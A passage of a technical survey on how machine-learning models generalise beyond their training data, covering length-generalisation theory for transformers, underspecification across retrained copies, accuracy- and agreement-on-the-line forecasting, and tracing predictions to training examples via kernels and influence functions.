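The table is limited evidence, because failing to find a short program doesn't prove that there is none. Zhou and colleagues also rewrote the hard tasks so that short programs existed. For addition, they labelled the digits and had the transformer write the answer from the last digit to the first, so that each carry depended on what it had just written. Most networks trained on more than 40 digits then added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when the carry ran through the whole sum. For parity, the transformer wrote down the running result at each 1, and most networks trained beyond length 35 were perfect at length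 50. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) changes the architecture instead, and reports better results on copying, parity and addition from a transformer that repeats its layers more often for harder problems.

### A theorem about length

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, turned the idea into a theorem using a related language, C-RASP. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that have some property, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine yes-or-no results. The same program can decide whether a string of 10 symbols or 10,000 has more a's than b's by counting both and comparing the counts.

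The theorem concerns an idealised learner. For each n, the learner is given the correct output for every input up to length n/2 and picks roughly the simplest transformer that reproduces them all, where complexity includes the size of the weights. If a C-RASP program solves the task, then for all large enough n the transformer the learner picks is correct on every input up to length n. This works because limiting complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong one fails on some input, so once the training inputs are long enough, only correct ones remain.

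The position encoding determines which programs are allowed. Without an encoding, a program can't refer to positions. With a learned encoding for each position, it can look a fixed number of steps back and use repeating patterns, such as whether a position is even. Recognising strings of even length requires a program that can use such patterns.

Huang and colleagues also proved that some tasks lie outside this class. If such a program can solve a task, the information about the first half of an input needed to process the second half fits into a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Counting meets this limit, since a count of up to 1,000 takes about 10 bits. Copying an arbitrary string of 1,000 symbols exceeds it, as does adding long numbers.

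The researchers trained transformers on inputs up to length 50 and tested them at lengths 101 to 150. The results agreed with the theory on eight algorithmic tasks and on 17 languages from an earlier benchmark. The researchers had found programs for 13 of those languages. However, they chose the training settings by performance at lengths up to 100, so they had already selected networks that worked on inputs somewhat longer than those in training.

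### Results from 2026

The theorem gives no value for how long the training inputs must be. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can compute this length from the size of the C-RASP program, even for programs with two layers. If one could, we could decide whether two programs always agree by trying all inputs up to that length. Because C-RASP programs can encode any polynomial equation in whole numbers, we could then also decide whether any such equation has a solution, which no algorithm can do in general. For transformers with fixed numerical precision, Yang and colleagues found a bound that grows exponentially with the size of the program, and in the worst case inputs that long are necessary.

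Parity, the task of deciding whether a string has an even number of a's, shows why the amount of training data matters. No C-RASP program can do this for strings with any number of a's. If a string has at most 50 a's, a program can check whether the count is 0, 2, 4 and so on, so the theory predicts that transformers will succeed, yet they fail. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a bound on the number of training examples needed, which grows exponentially with the limit on a's. The bound grows much more slowly for checking whether a string has more than 50 a's, and transformers did much better on such tasks. These are upper bounds, so they are consistent with the failure on parity but don't prove that it had to happen.

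Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared seven theories on the same tasks. They trained small transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32, tested them up to size 256, and judged each task by the best of 135 networks with different sizes, position encodings and random starts. Predictions from C-RASP matched 13 of 16 outcomes. A forecast of failure on every task would have matched 10, as many as the next-best theory. Networks failed on eight of the nine tasks that C-RASP classed as hard and succeeded on five of the seven it classed as easy. The exception among the hard tasks was a single look-up by content, which basic C-RASP can't express because it counts or averages over positions instead of singling one out. The two exceptions among the easy tasks both involved brackets with limited nesting. In these experiments, different tasks needed different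 position encodings.

Extrapolation depends on training as well as on the task and the architecture. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, trained language models on texts of about 2,000 tokens and found that performance on longer texts first rose and then fell as training went on. With weight decay, the fall began much earlier. Without it, the best score on a long-text benchmark was 55% higher. This doesn't follow from Huang and colleagues' theorem, whose idealised learner, like weight decay, favours small weights.

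Dropout, which randomly sets some of a network's internal numbers to zero during training, helped with longer texts if it came just before each layer's weighted sums. Vasylenko and colleagues continued training the SmolLM3 model with this dropout on texts of 4,000 tokens. The model then found planted information without errors in texts 64 times as long. They had also limited many of its layers to a sliding window of 4,000 tokens, so those layers never had to look further back than in training.

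### Physical laws

The same equations describe both smooth and turbulent fluid flow, but a network trained only on smooth flow predicts turbulence badly. In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) attribute this to networks being built from too few kinds of function, which they classify by the differential equations the functions satisfy. Sine and cosine are the same kind because the second derivative of each is minus the function itself, while an exponential is a different kind. They also prove that the output of a network with one input and tanh or sigmoid units approaches a constant exponentially fast as the input moves far from zero in either direction.

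One proposed way to improve extrapolation is to add up the outputs of several subnetworks of different depths. On a sine wave, this reduced the mean squared error outside the training range from 1.172 to 0.082, and on a parabola from 0.218 to 0.149. On a tanh curve, where levelling off is correct, the error rose from 0.0018 to 0.0076. On electricity data, the error fell from 15.0 to 11.5 for the shortest forecasts but only from 12.2 to 12.0 for the longest.

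These gains can't last at larger distances. The subnetworks also consist of sigmoid units, so their sum approaches a constant too and can't keep following a sine wave. Dakhmouche and Gorji also prove that models without enough variety must miss some functions that fit the data. Their theorem assumes that every component satisfies one fixed linear equation, whatever its weights. A network's equation changes with its weights, so the theorem doesn't cover the networks they tested.

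### Can the model represent the target exactly?

*Exactness at Inference* proposes a stricter test, under which a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes something with the same structure as the process that generated the data, not just a close approximation of it.

Fitting x² more closely on the training range doesn't help a ReLU network extrapolate it. If the network approximates the curve between 0 and 3 with straight pieces 0.1 wide that touch it at both ends, the largest error in that range is 0.0025. With pieces 0.001 wide, the error is less than a millionth. Either way, the last piece continues past 3 as a line with a slope of about 6, while the curve keeps getting steeper. The same kind of network can extrapolate a linear target exactly, because straight pieces match the target's structure.

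A formula that computes a probability exactly meets the criterion even though its output isn't yes or no, and a network that rounds its answer to yes or no can still fail. In a system with several parts, each output has the limits of every fitted part used to calculate it. In Xu and colleagues' gravity task, the built-in feature is exact, so the limits come from the modules that add up the pulls.

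Exactness also affects whether a model can recognise when its training data determine the answer to a query. In one test, the target was a wave whose frequency changed with distance from a centre. The training data determined the answers to 56.3% of the distant queries, and an exact model could identify which ones. Groups of neural networks were confidently wrong on those queries, and measures based on distance from the data rated the same queries as the most uncertain.

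However, an architecture that can represent the target may still not learn it. The network that received logarithms of the planets' data could have represented Kepler's law as a linear formula, but it did badly on distant planets. A model can also extrapolate usefully without being exact. Linear regression based on this form of Kepler's law extrapolated well, even though the formula is only an approximation because it ignores the planet's own mass.

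### Who supplies the structure?

Designers have to know the right structure before they can build it into a network. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the right nonlinear steps often takes expertise in the subject or an extensive search over models. *Exactness at Inference* argues that every known repair works because a person supplied the right structure in advance.

An architecture search still needs a way to choose between architectures. The graph networks that used a sum did well enough on graphs like those in training, so a search that scored networks only on such graphs might not have replaced the sum with a minimum. The search would need some examples from outside the training range, as Huang and colleagues had when they chose settings by performance up to length 100.

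Pretraining could provide structure that the network's designers did not build in. Xu and colleagues suggest that training on broad unlabelled data may produce features that make the remaining task nearly linear, or that place unfamiliar inputs near familiar ones. Whether this helps depends on what the broad data contain. The pretrained forecaster TimesFM continued a sine wave well, but it also continued the polynomial as a wave.

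Altabaa and colleagues also tested five pretrained language models on 17 of their tasks, without letting them write out intermediate steps. At an input size of 128, the models solved only two of the tasks. They failed to decide which of two symbols was more common, although small transformers trained on that task could do it at size 256.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. If so, the designer provides only a general preference for certain short programs, and varied data rule out the wrong ones. This fits their counting experiment, in which networks trained on sequences of a single length did not generalise at all. Networks also learned addition faster when they wrote the answer in reverse, which takes a shorter program. Zhou and colleagues call this idea a toy model and don't claim that the trained weights carry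 out the program. For addition and parity, they had to choose the labels, the order of the digits and the intermediate steps, which they could do because they already knew the algorithms.

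## Can tests on some unfamiliar inputs forecast behaviour on others?

An agency that buys a trained model cannot choose its architecture, but it can run the model on inputs whose correct outputs it knows and use the results to judge how the model will do on other inputs. Models that score the same on the usual test, which uses held-out examples from the training distribution, can behave very differently on inputs outside that distribution.

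### One hundred copies of a language model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random starting weights of the final classification layer and the order of the training examples.

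On held-out MNLI pairs, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, a collection of pairs designed to expose shallow rules. One such rule is that a sentence entails any other sentence made up of its words. By this rule, "the doctor visited the lawyer" entails "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs that swap subject and object like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing gives 50%.

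The copies performed fairly consistently on five of HANS's six main categories. On the sixth, where the word-overlap rule gives the wrong answer, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. Tests on the other five categories would not have revealed this variation.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, and that a learner with a weak inductive bias can end up at any of them. Consistent with this, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that the copies that relied on word overlap and those that used syntax lie in separate low-error regions of weight space.

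### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models resemble Aguilar and colleagues' observationally equivalent candidates, except that ordinary retraining produces them.

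D'Amour and colleagues distinguish cases where retrained copies of a model fail in different ways from cases where a model fails because it learned a misleading pattern that holds in the training data. One classifier of skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks did predict cancer in the training data, so we would expect every retrained copy to use them. If the copies instead fail in different ways, the training data do not determine which way of classifying is right.

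The researchers trained 50 copies of the image network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger pretrained network. The table shows each network's average accuracy across its copies, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
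| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet (familiar objects in unusual settings) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images was also little help in choosing the copies that did better on corrupted ones, because the two were only weakly correlated and none of the correlations was statistically distinguishable from zero.

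The copies had similar accuracies on ObjectNet, but two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers to 50.9% of its images on average, compared with 24.5% of ordinary images from the same classes. We could therefore forecast a new copy's accuracy on ObjectNet quite well, but not its answer to a particular photograph.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared models that differ much more than these copies. They trained many kinds of model on one distribution and measured each model's accuracy on that distribution and on a shifted one. When they plotted the second accuracy against the first, the points often lay close to a straight line, usually well below the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal.

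The line is clearest on the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The line had an R² of 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2, a later collection of similar photographs, and 0.984 for 162 models that classified satellite images from later years.

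Kernel machines, nearest-neighbour methods and neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 followed the same line. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

This is compatible with the variation between retrained copies. A line through models of very different quality can fit almost perfectly even if models of nearly equal quality scatter a little around it. The ResNet-50 copies differed by about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary images, so a line would predict almost no difference between them on shifted images. The observed differences are scatter around the line, which was small on ObjectNet and large on pixelated images.

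Miller and colleagues show how a line can arise in a simple case. Suppose that the inputs of two equally common classes form round clouds centred at μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ and no bias term then has accuracy Φ(z), where z = θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖). Now let the shift multiply the centre by α, move it a distance β in a random direction Δ, and multiply the standard deviation by γ. The new accuracy is Φ(z′), where

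z′ = (α/γ)·z + β(θ·Δ)/(γσ‖θ‖)

With many features, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the last term is close to zero. This leaves a line with slope α/γ, which is the same for every linear classifier. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, an accuracy of 97.7% falls to 91.9%, and one of 84.1% falls to 75.8%.

The argument requires that the direction of the shift be unrelated to the classifier's weights and that the clouds keep their shape. Miller and colleagues tested the second condition by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was 0.44 with noise of equal strength in every direction, which changes the shape, and 0.93 with noise whose pattern of variation matched that of the images.

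The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar inputs can also break down on real data. In Camelyon17, networks look for tumours in tissue samples, and the test samples come from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Fitting the line requires correct labels from the new distribution, which are usually unavailable. For neural networks, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Agreement-on-the-Line* by measuring how often two networks give the same answer, which needs no labels. Where accuracy followed a line, agreement between pairs of networks followed nearly the same line.

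For example, suppose the agency has six networks, grouped in three pairs, that predict whether a home will sell for more than €300,000. It runs all six on held-out old homes and on suburban homes that have not sold yet.

| Pair | Agreement on old homes (probit) | Agreement on suburban homes (probit) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 84.1% (1.0) | 72.6% (0.6) |
| B | 93.3% (1.5) | 84.1% (1.0) |
| C | 97.7% (2.0) | 91.9% (1.4) |

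1. The agency checks that the three points lie on a line. They do, and the line is: suburban probit = 0.8 × old probit − 0.2.
2. It takes a network whose accuracy on old homes is 90%. The probit of 90% is 1.28.
3. It applies the agreement line to this accuracy, which gives 0.8 × 1.28 − 0.2, or about 0.82.
4. It converts back. Φ(0.82) is about 0.79, so the estimated accuracy in the suburb is just under 80%.

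A real application would need many more pairs, because a good fit through three points could be luck.

Baek and colleagues tested eight shifts with at least 50 networks each. On all six shifts where accuracy followed a clear line, agreement did too. On satellite images, the slopes were 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement. Only on CIFAR-10.2 did the two slopes differ by more than chance would explain (0.768 and 0.839). On datasets where agreement followed a line, the estimates were wrong by at most 2% on average. On Camelyon17, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line (R² values of 0.26 and 0.23), so a user would have seen the problem at the first step.

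Baek and colleagues know of no prior reason why the accuracy and agreement lines should match, and the match appears to be specific to neural networks. On foggy CIFAR-10 images, support vector machines and random forests followed the same accuracy line as the networks, but their agreement followed a different line.

Agreement also depends only on the inputs and the models. If interest rates jump and the same homes start to sell for less, the networks agree as often as before, so the method forecasts no loss of accuracy. It can therefore work only for changes that leave some trace in the inputs.

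### A line that slopes the wrong way

Models with better in-distribution accuracy can even have worse OOD accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) traces this to wrong labels in the training data combined with nuisance features, which have no bearing on the correct label. A model that fits every wrong label has to tell the mislabelled examples apart from the rest, and it uses nuisance features to do so. These features may do little harm on familiar data, but a shift in them can change many of the model's answers.

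Their theorem concerns a linear classifier that uses k nuisance features, with weights between τ and M in size. The shift leaves the useful features alone and adds a random amount to each nuisance feature. On average this lowers the classifier's score by at least γ per unit of weight, and σ limits how much each random amount varies. If no positive score exceeds C, and C is at most τγk, the chance that the shift turns a positive answer negative is at least

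1 − exp(−(τγk − C)² / (2σ²M²k))

The average reduction in the score grows in proportion to k, while the random variation grows only in proportion to √k. With the illustrative values τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2, the bound is about 22% for 50 nuisance features and about 99% for 100.

More data can make this worse. At a fixed rate of labelling errors, a larger sample contains more wrong labels. In Sanyal and colleagues' linear experiments, the classifier then used more nuisance features, and its accuracy rose on familiar data but fell on shifted data.

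In Miller and colleagues' theory, the shift points in a random direction, which hardly affects any given classifier. Sanyal and colleagues assume that the shift works against the classifier's weights. They argue that a shift exactly perpendicular to the weights is very unlikely and that a slight tilt is enough for their bound to apply. But such a tilt makes γ small, so the bound is strong only if the classifier uses many nuisance features.

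They also trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was misleadingly linked to the label. When they corrupted labels with probability 0.5, networks that fitted the training set perfectly showed the reversed relation. The relation was positive without the corruption, and positive but weaker when networks did not fit the corrupted labels perfectly. A corruption rate of 0.5 is extreme, so the experiment shows that a reversal can happen in real images but not that it is common. On coloured images of handwritten digits, the reversal appeared only at the higher noise levels.

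### The choice of test sets

The relationship between accuracy on one test and accuracy on another can also depend on which models and tests researchers include. *LCA-on-the-Line* (Shi, Gare and colleagues, 2024) compared 36 image classifiers trained on ImageNet labels with 39 vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from images and text together. Ordinary ImageNet accuracy predicted the accuracy of all 75 models well on ImageNet-V2, a careful re-creation of ImageNet's test set, but hardly at all on four tests with larger shifts.

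| Test set | R² with ImageNet accuracy | R² with severity of ImageNet mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.962 | 0.339 |
| Sketches | 0.075 | 0.816 |
| Art, cartoons and toys | 0.020 | 0.779 |
| Photographs that an ImageNet network had misclassified | 0.009 | 0.704 |
| ObjectNet | 0.273 | 0.915 |

The two families followed separate lines. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 73.3% on ImageNet and 36.1% on images of art, cartoons and toys. A CLIP model of similar design scored 57.9% and 56.2% on the same two tests. A line fitted to the first family would have badly underestimated the second family's accuracy on those images.

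The last column uses Shi and colleagues' measure, which scores each mistake by the distance between the wrong label and the right one in a taxonomy, so calling a cat a dog counts as less severe than calling it a car. The measure put both families on one line for the four larger shifts, but it did much worse than plain accuracy on ImageNet-V2. Someone facing a new shift would have to guess which of the two measures to trust.

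Shi and colleagues object that many studies of generalisation used only mild shifts, such as ImageNet-V2, or artificial noise. Choosing especially hard inputs also affects the result. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked ten vision-language models, including GPT-4o, whether particular objects appeared in photographs. Most models' accuracy was 20% to 30% lower on the hardest questions than on ordinary ones. But the researchers had selected the hardest questions by keeping cases where two models, CLIP and BLIP-2, both matched the object poorly to the image, so the drop on unfamiliar photographs picked at random would probably be smaller.

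### Comparing the forecasting methods

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods of predicting OOD performance without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 test sets. For each test set, they calculated the rank correlation between each method's scores and the models' true accuracies, which is 1 if the method puts the models in the right order and −1 if it reverses the order. They called a method effective on a test set if the correlation was above 0.7.

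The table shows six of the test sets and two of the better methods. The confidence method learns a threshold from held-out data and estimates a model's accuracy as the share of new inputs on which the model's confidence exceeds that threshold.

| Test set | Agreement | Confidence threshold | Effective methods, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.99 | 0.95 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5 |
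| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | −0.64 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women | −0.53 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Faces of blond men | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0 |

Agreement was effective on 20 of the 29 test sets and the confidence threshold on 19. Yu and colleagues point out that the methods did best on artificial corruptions, the tests earlier papers had used most.

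The methods can fail when networks learn a shortcut, as the face images show. The networks had to judge whether a person's hair was blond, and the training images contained mostly blond women and dark-haired men. Networks trained on these images tend to classify blond men as not blond, with high confidence. Networks that share this shortcut also agree with one another, so neither confidence nor agreement reveals the errors. The methods worked about as well as usual when Yu and colleagues made separate predictions for each object category in a set of photographs, drawings and paintings, where no such shortcut was present.

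The benchmark is somewhat harsh on agreement, because it includes test sets such as Camelyon17 where a user who first checked for a line would not have used the method. It is lenient in another respect, because a rank correlation measures only the order of the models. A method that estimated accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% for three models whose true accuracies were 70%, 80% and 90% would get a perfect score.

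### From one shifted test to another

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested whether language models that do unusually well on one shifted test also do well on others. They fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on up to 128 examples from one of eight datasets of sentence pairs, then tested them on the other seven. The table shows some results for the largest model in each family after training on 128 examples from SNLI, whose pairs are based on image captions. Guessing gives 50%.

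| Test set | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail (science exam questions) | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| PAWS (pairs with scrambled words) | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT and OLMo2 were nearly equal on SNLI and MNLI, but OPT was far better on SciTail and OLMo2 was far better on PAWS. Testing on SciTail alone would have suggested the wrong winner on PAWS, and vice versa.

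Scores on different tests can rise together just because the model is getting better at the task in general. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues measured accuracy at many points during fine-tuning and fitted a curve that predicts each OOD score from the in-distribution score. They then subtracted the predicted scores from the actual ones and correlated the differences between tests, which gives a partial correlation. In a hypothetical example, a model's SNLI accuracy at one point predicts 70% on test A and 60% on test B, but the model scores 74% and 57%. The differences are +4 and −3 points. If positive differences on A usually come with negative ones on B, the partial correlation is negative.

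The researchers found no overall trend. The same two tests could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and correlations were not stronger for larger models. A general gain in skill may therefore carry over to other tests, but an unusually good result on one shifted test is weak evidence about another. The study covers one task, with three training runs per setting, and follows models through fine-tuning instead of comparing many finished ones. The researchers also could not rule out that the models had seen some of the tests in pretraining.

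### From an average to a single home

Each of these forecasts is an average over a sample of new inputs. If the agency estimates that its model gives the right answer for 80% of suburban homes, it should expect one wrong answer in five, but it doesn't know which homes the model will get wrong. The errors might be spread evenly, or they might include every home above 140 square metres.

With labels, the agency can put an upper limit on the average error rate. Suppose it checks the model on 1,000 suburban sales picked at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 0.3%, the chance of finding none would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%, so the agency can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%. This reasoning works for any model and requires no assumption about how prices depend on size.

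But it covers only the distribution from which the agency drew the sales, so it places no limit on the errors for villas of 400 square metres. Even the agreement method requires a sample of villas, though not their prices. To forecast errors on a kind of home that nobody has sampled, the agency needs either an assumption about the model's function or knowledge of how the model computes its answers.

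## Can a prediction be traced to the training examples behind it?

One way to learn how a model reaches an answer is to find which training examples are responsible for it. If the agency knew that its price for a 400-square-metre home depended almost entirely on two odd sales, it would have reason to distrust that price. Researchers can calculate each example's contribution exactly for kernel machines but only approximately for neural networks, and they disagree about how far to trust the approximations.

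### Kernel machines as sums over examples

Suppose training chooses, from a kernel's function space (the RKHS), the function that minimises the training loss plus a penalty that grows with the function's norm. By the representer theorem, the chosen function always has the form

f(x) = c₁k(x₁, x) + … + cₙk(xₙ, x)

with one fixed coefficient per training example. To prove this, split any function in the space into a part with this form and a remainder that is perpendicular to every k(xᵢ, ·). By the reproducing property, the remainder is zero at every training input. It can't improve the fit, but it does increase the norm, so the best function has no remainder.

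A support vector machine has this form with cᵢ = αᵢyᵢ, plus an unpenalized bias term. The posterior mean of a Gaussian process with zero prior mean also has this form. The table lists every contribution for the earlier RBF machine with three training points.

| Source | Contribution at x = 0.5 | Contribution at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive example at 0 | +1.064 | 0.000 |
| Negative example at 2 | −0.072 | 0.000 |
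| Negative example at −2 | −0.001 | 0.000 |
| Bias term | −0.342 | −0.342 |
| Total | 0.649 | −0.342 |

At x = 0.5 the prediction is positive because the input is close to the positive example. At x = 10 no example contributes more than about 10⁻²⁸, so the prediction is almost entirely the bias term. The agency could make the same check on any home without knowing its price, and see when no past sale supports the prediction.

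But deleting an example can change the output by a different amount than its contribution. If we delete the example at 2 and train again, b becomes 0 and the output at x = 0.5 rises from 0.649 to 0.791, about twice the change that the table suggests. At x = 10, the output goes from −0.342 to practically zero, although the deleted example had no visible contribution there. The list of contributions does not show that the examples jointly determine b.

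A kernel machine's predictions depend closely enough on individual training examples to create a privacy risk. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) describes an attack that recovers the training data by querying the model.

### Reading off the features

An additive kernel is a sum of one kernel per feature. The function is then a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, so the agency can plot the effects of floor area and age separately. With RBF kernels, it would see that for a 400-square-metre home built in 1990, the age curve is still supported by training data, while the area curve has fallen to zero. But the model can't represent interactions between features.

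Per-feature length scales give a rougher indication of what a prediction depends on. Suppose the length scale is 20 square metres for area and 200 years for age. A difference of 50 square metres reduces the similarity of two homes to 0.04, while a difference of 50 years reduces it only to 0.97, so age hardly affects the predicted price. This may not hold beyond the sample. If nearly all the homes in it were between 20 and 40 years old, the data contain little evidence about the effect of age, which might matter for a home built in 1750.

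These readings become less useful as models grow. On noisy data, a support vector machine may keep hundreds of the 1,000 sales as support vectors, and each prediction is then a sum of hundreds of small positive and negative terms. With many input features, the training examples can also become about equally similar to a new input, so none stands out in the list. For example, if inputs have 1,000 independent features, each with a standard normal distribution, about 95% of pairs are between 42.7 and 46.7 apart. An RBF kernel with γ = 0.001 gives those pairs a similarity between 0.11 and 0.16.

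### Domingos's path kernel

For a neural network, the natural starting point is the tangent kernel Θ, because each small training step changes the output at x by a sum of terms, one per training example. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, added up these changes over the whole of training. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the trained network is

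f(x) = f₀(x) + Σ aᵢK(xᵢ, x)

where f₀ is the network before training. K, the path kernel, is Θ integrated over the course of training. With squared error, aᵢ is the average of the remaining error yᵢ − f(xᵢ) during training, weighted by Θ(xᵢ, x) at each moment. The formula holds for any architecture. Domingos concluded that a network's weights are in effect a superposition of its training examples, and that this helps to explain why networks get worse quickly as inputs move away from the training data.

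The main objection, mentioned earlier, is that the weights aᵢ depend on the new input x, which Domingos notes in a remark. Suppose training has two steps, and the remaining error on one example is 4 at the first and 1 at the second. The tangent kernel between this example and input A is 1 at the first step and 0 at the second, and for input B it is 0 and then 1. The path kernel is 1 for both inputs, but the example adds 4 to the output at A and only 1 at B, whereas an ordinary kernel machine would add the same amount to both.

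Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, call this dependence "difficult to interpret". They prefer the weaker statement that the change in the network at each moment of training is exactly a kernel machine, though the finished network is not. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) gives an exact version of this for ordinary training, where steps have a finite size, and shows that a network trained for N steps equals a sum of N kernel machines, one per step.

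The formula also doesn't imply that networks fail far from their data. The path kernel of a linear model is the linear kernel, which continues a straight line forever. Domingos also points out that the peaks of a sine wave are close together in the path kernel, even when their inputs are far apart.

An experiment by Courtois and colleagues supports the same point. For each position in a string of 128 zeros and ones, a network had to output whether the number of ones so far was odd. They trained on strings with exactly ten ones. A network whose layers matched the steps of a correct algorithm had an error of about 10⁻⁷ on strings with twenty ones. When they inserted extra layers, the error was about 10⁻³ on strings with ten ones and 10⁻² on strings with twenty. Domingos's formula doesn't distinguish between the two architectures, so it can't determine whether a network extrapolates.

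Freezing the tangent kernel at the end of training and fitting new coefficients that don't depend on x gives a true kernel machine. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) reports that in two comparisons this machine's error was about 6% above the network's. With the kernel from before training, the error was about four times the network's in one comparison and ten times in the other. Training therefore stores much of what the network learns in the kernel. The list of training examples' contributions to a prediction is exact for the frozen machine and approximate for the network.

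### Unfamiliar digits

*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* extends Domingos's formula to optimisers used in practice. The extended formula describes the average output over random batches, with an error that shrinks as the step size does. Momentum makes an example's past contributions fade exponentially, and adaptive methods such as Adam rescale the directions in which the formula compares gradients. The paper also proves that, under its assumptions, the error left after training lies almost entirely in components of the target that the tangent kernel cannot fit.

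Its experiments apply this to handwritten digits. When a network was trained on the digits 0 to 4, the gradients for those digits formed clear clusters, while the gradients for 5 to 9 stayed mixed together. This is weak evidence for a forecasting method, because no training example carried the labels 5 to 9, so the network was certain to fail on them. The clusters also come from a two-dimensional picture of a high-dimensional space, which can mislead. In a second, more informative test, a network trained on handwriting recognised printed 6, 7 and 9 poorly and the other printed digits fairly well. Accuracy tended to be higher where the printed digits' gradients were more similar to the handwritten ones.

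The paper also proposes a diagnostic that needs no labels, which checks whether the gradients at new inputs raise the rank of the table of training gradients. In its example, a ReLU network with six hidden units was trained on inputs from 0 to 1.98, but one unit switched on only above 2. Training never adjusted that unit, so its contribution to predictions above 2 came from its starting weights. The gradients at those inputs pointed in directions that no training gradient covered, which raised the rank, and the test error stayed higher than when all six units were active in training.

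In a large network, this check would probably raise constant false alarms. A thousand training images can cover at most 1,000 of a million weight directions, so almost any new image, even a familiar one, would add a new direction.

### Influence functions

Deleting the example at 2 from the support vector machine changed outputs in ways that were not apparent from its contribution. Influence functions estimate how an output would change if we removed a training example, or added a copy, and trained again. The agency could measure this with 1,000 retraining runs, but nobody can do that for a large language model. In 2017 Koh and Liang brought influence functions, which avoid the retraining, from classical statistics into deep learning.

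1. Give example m an extra weight ε in the average training loss over N examples. Setting ε to 1/N adds a copy of the example, and −1/N removes it.
2. At the minimum of the loss, its derivatives with respect to the model's weights are zero. For them to stay zero as ε changes, the weights must move by −H⁻¹∇Lₘ per unit of ε. Here ∇Lₘ is the gradient of the example's loss, and H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the average loss.
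3. The output at x therefore changes by −∇f(x)·H⁻¹∇Lₘ per unit of ε.

The influence formula is approximate because it treats removing an example entirely as if it were a tiny change. For example, fitting f(x) = wx by least squares to the examples (1, 3), (1, 3), (2, 6) and (2, 11) gives w = 4, so the output at x = 10 is 40. Without the last example, w is 3 and the output is 30. The influence formula predicts w = 3.4 and an output of 34, so it gets the direction right but captures only 60% of the change. The error shrinks when each example is a small part of the data.

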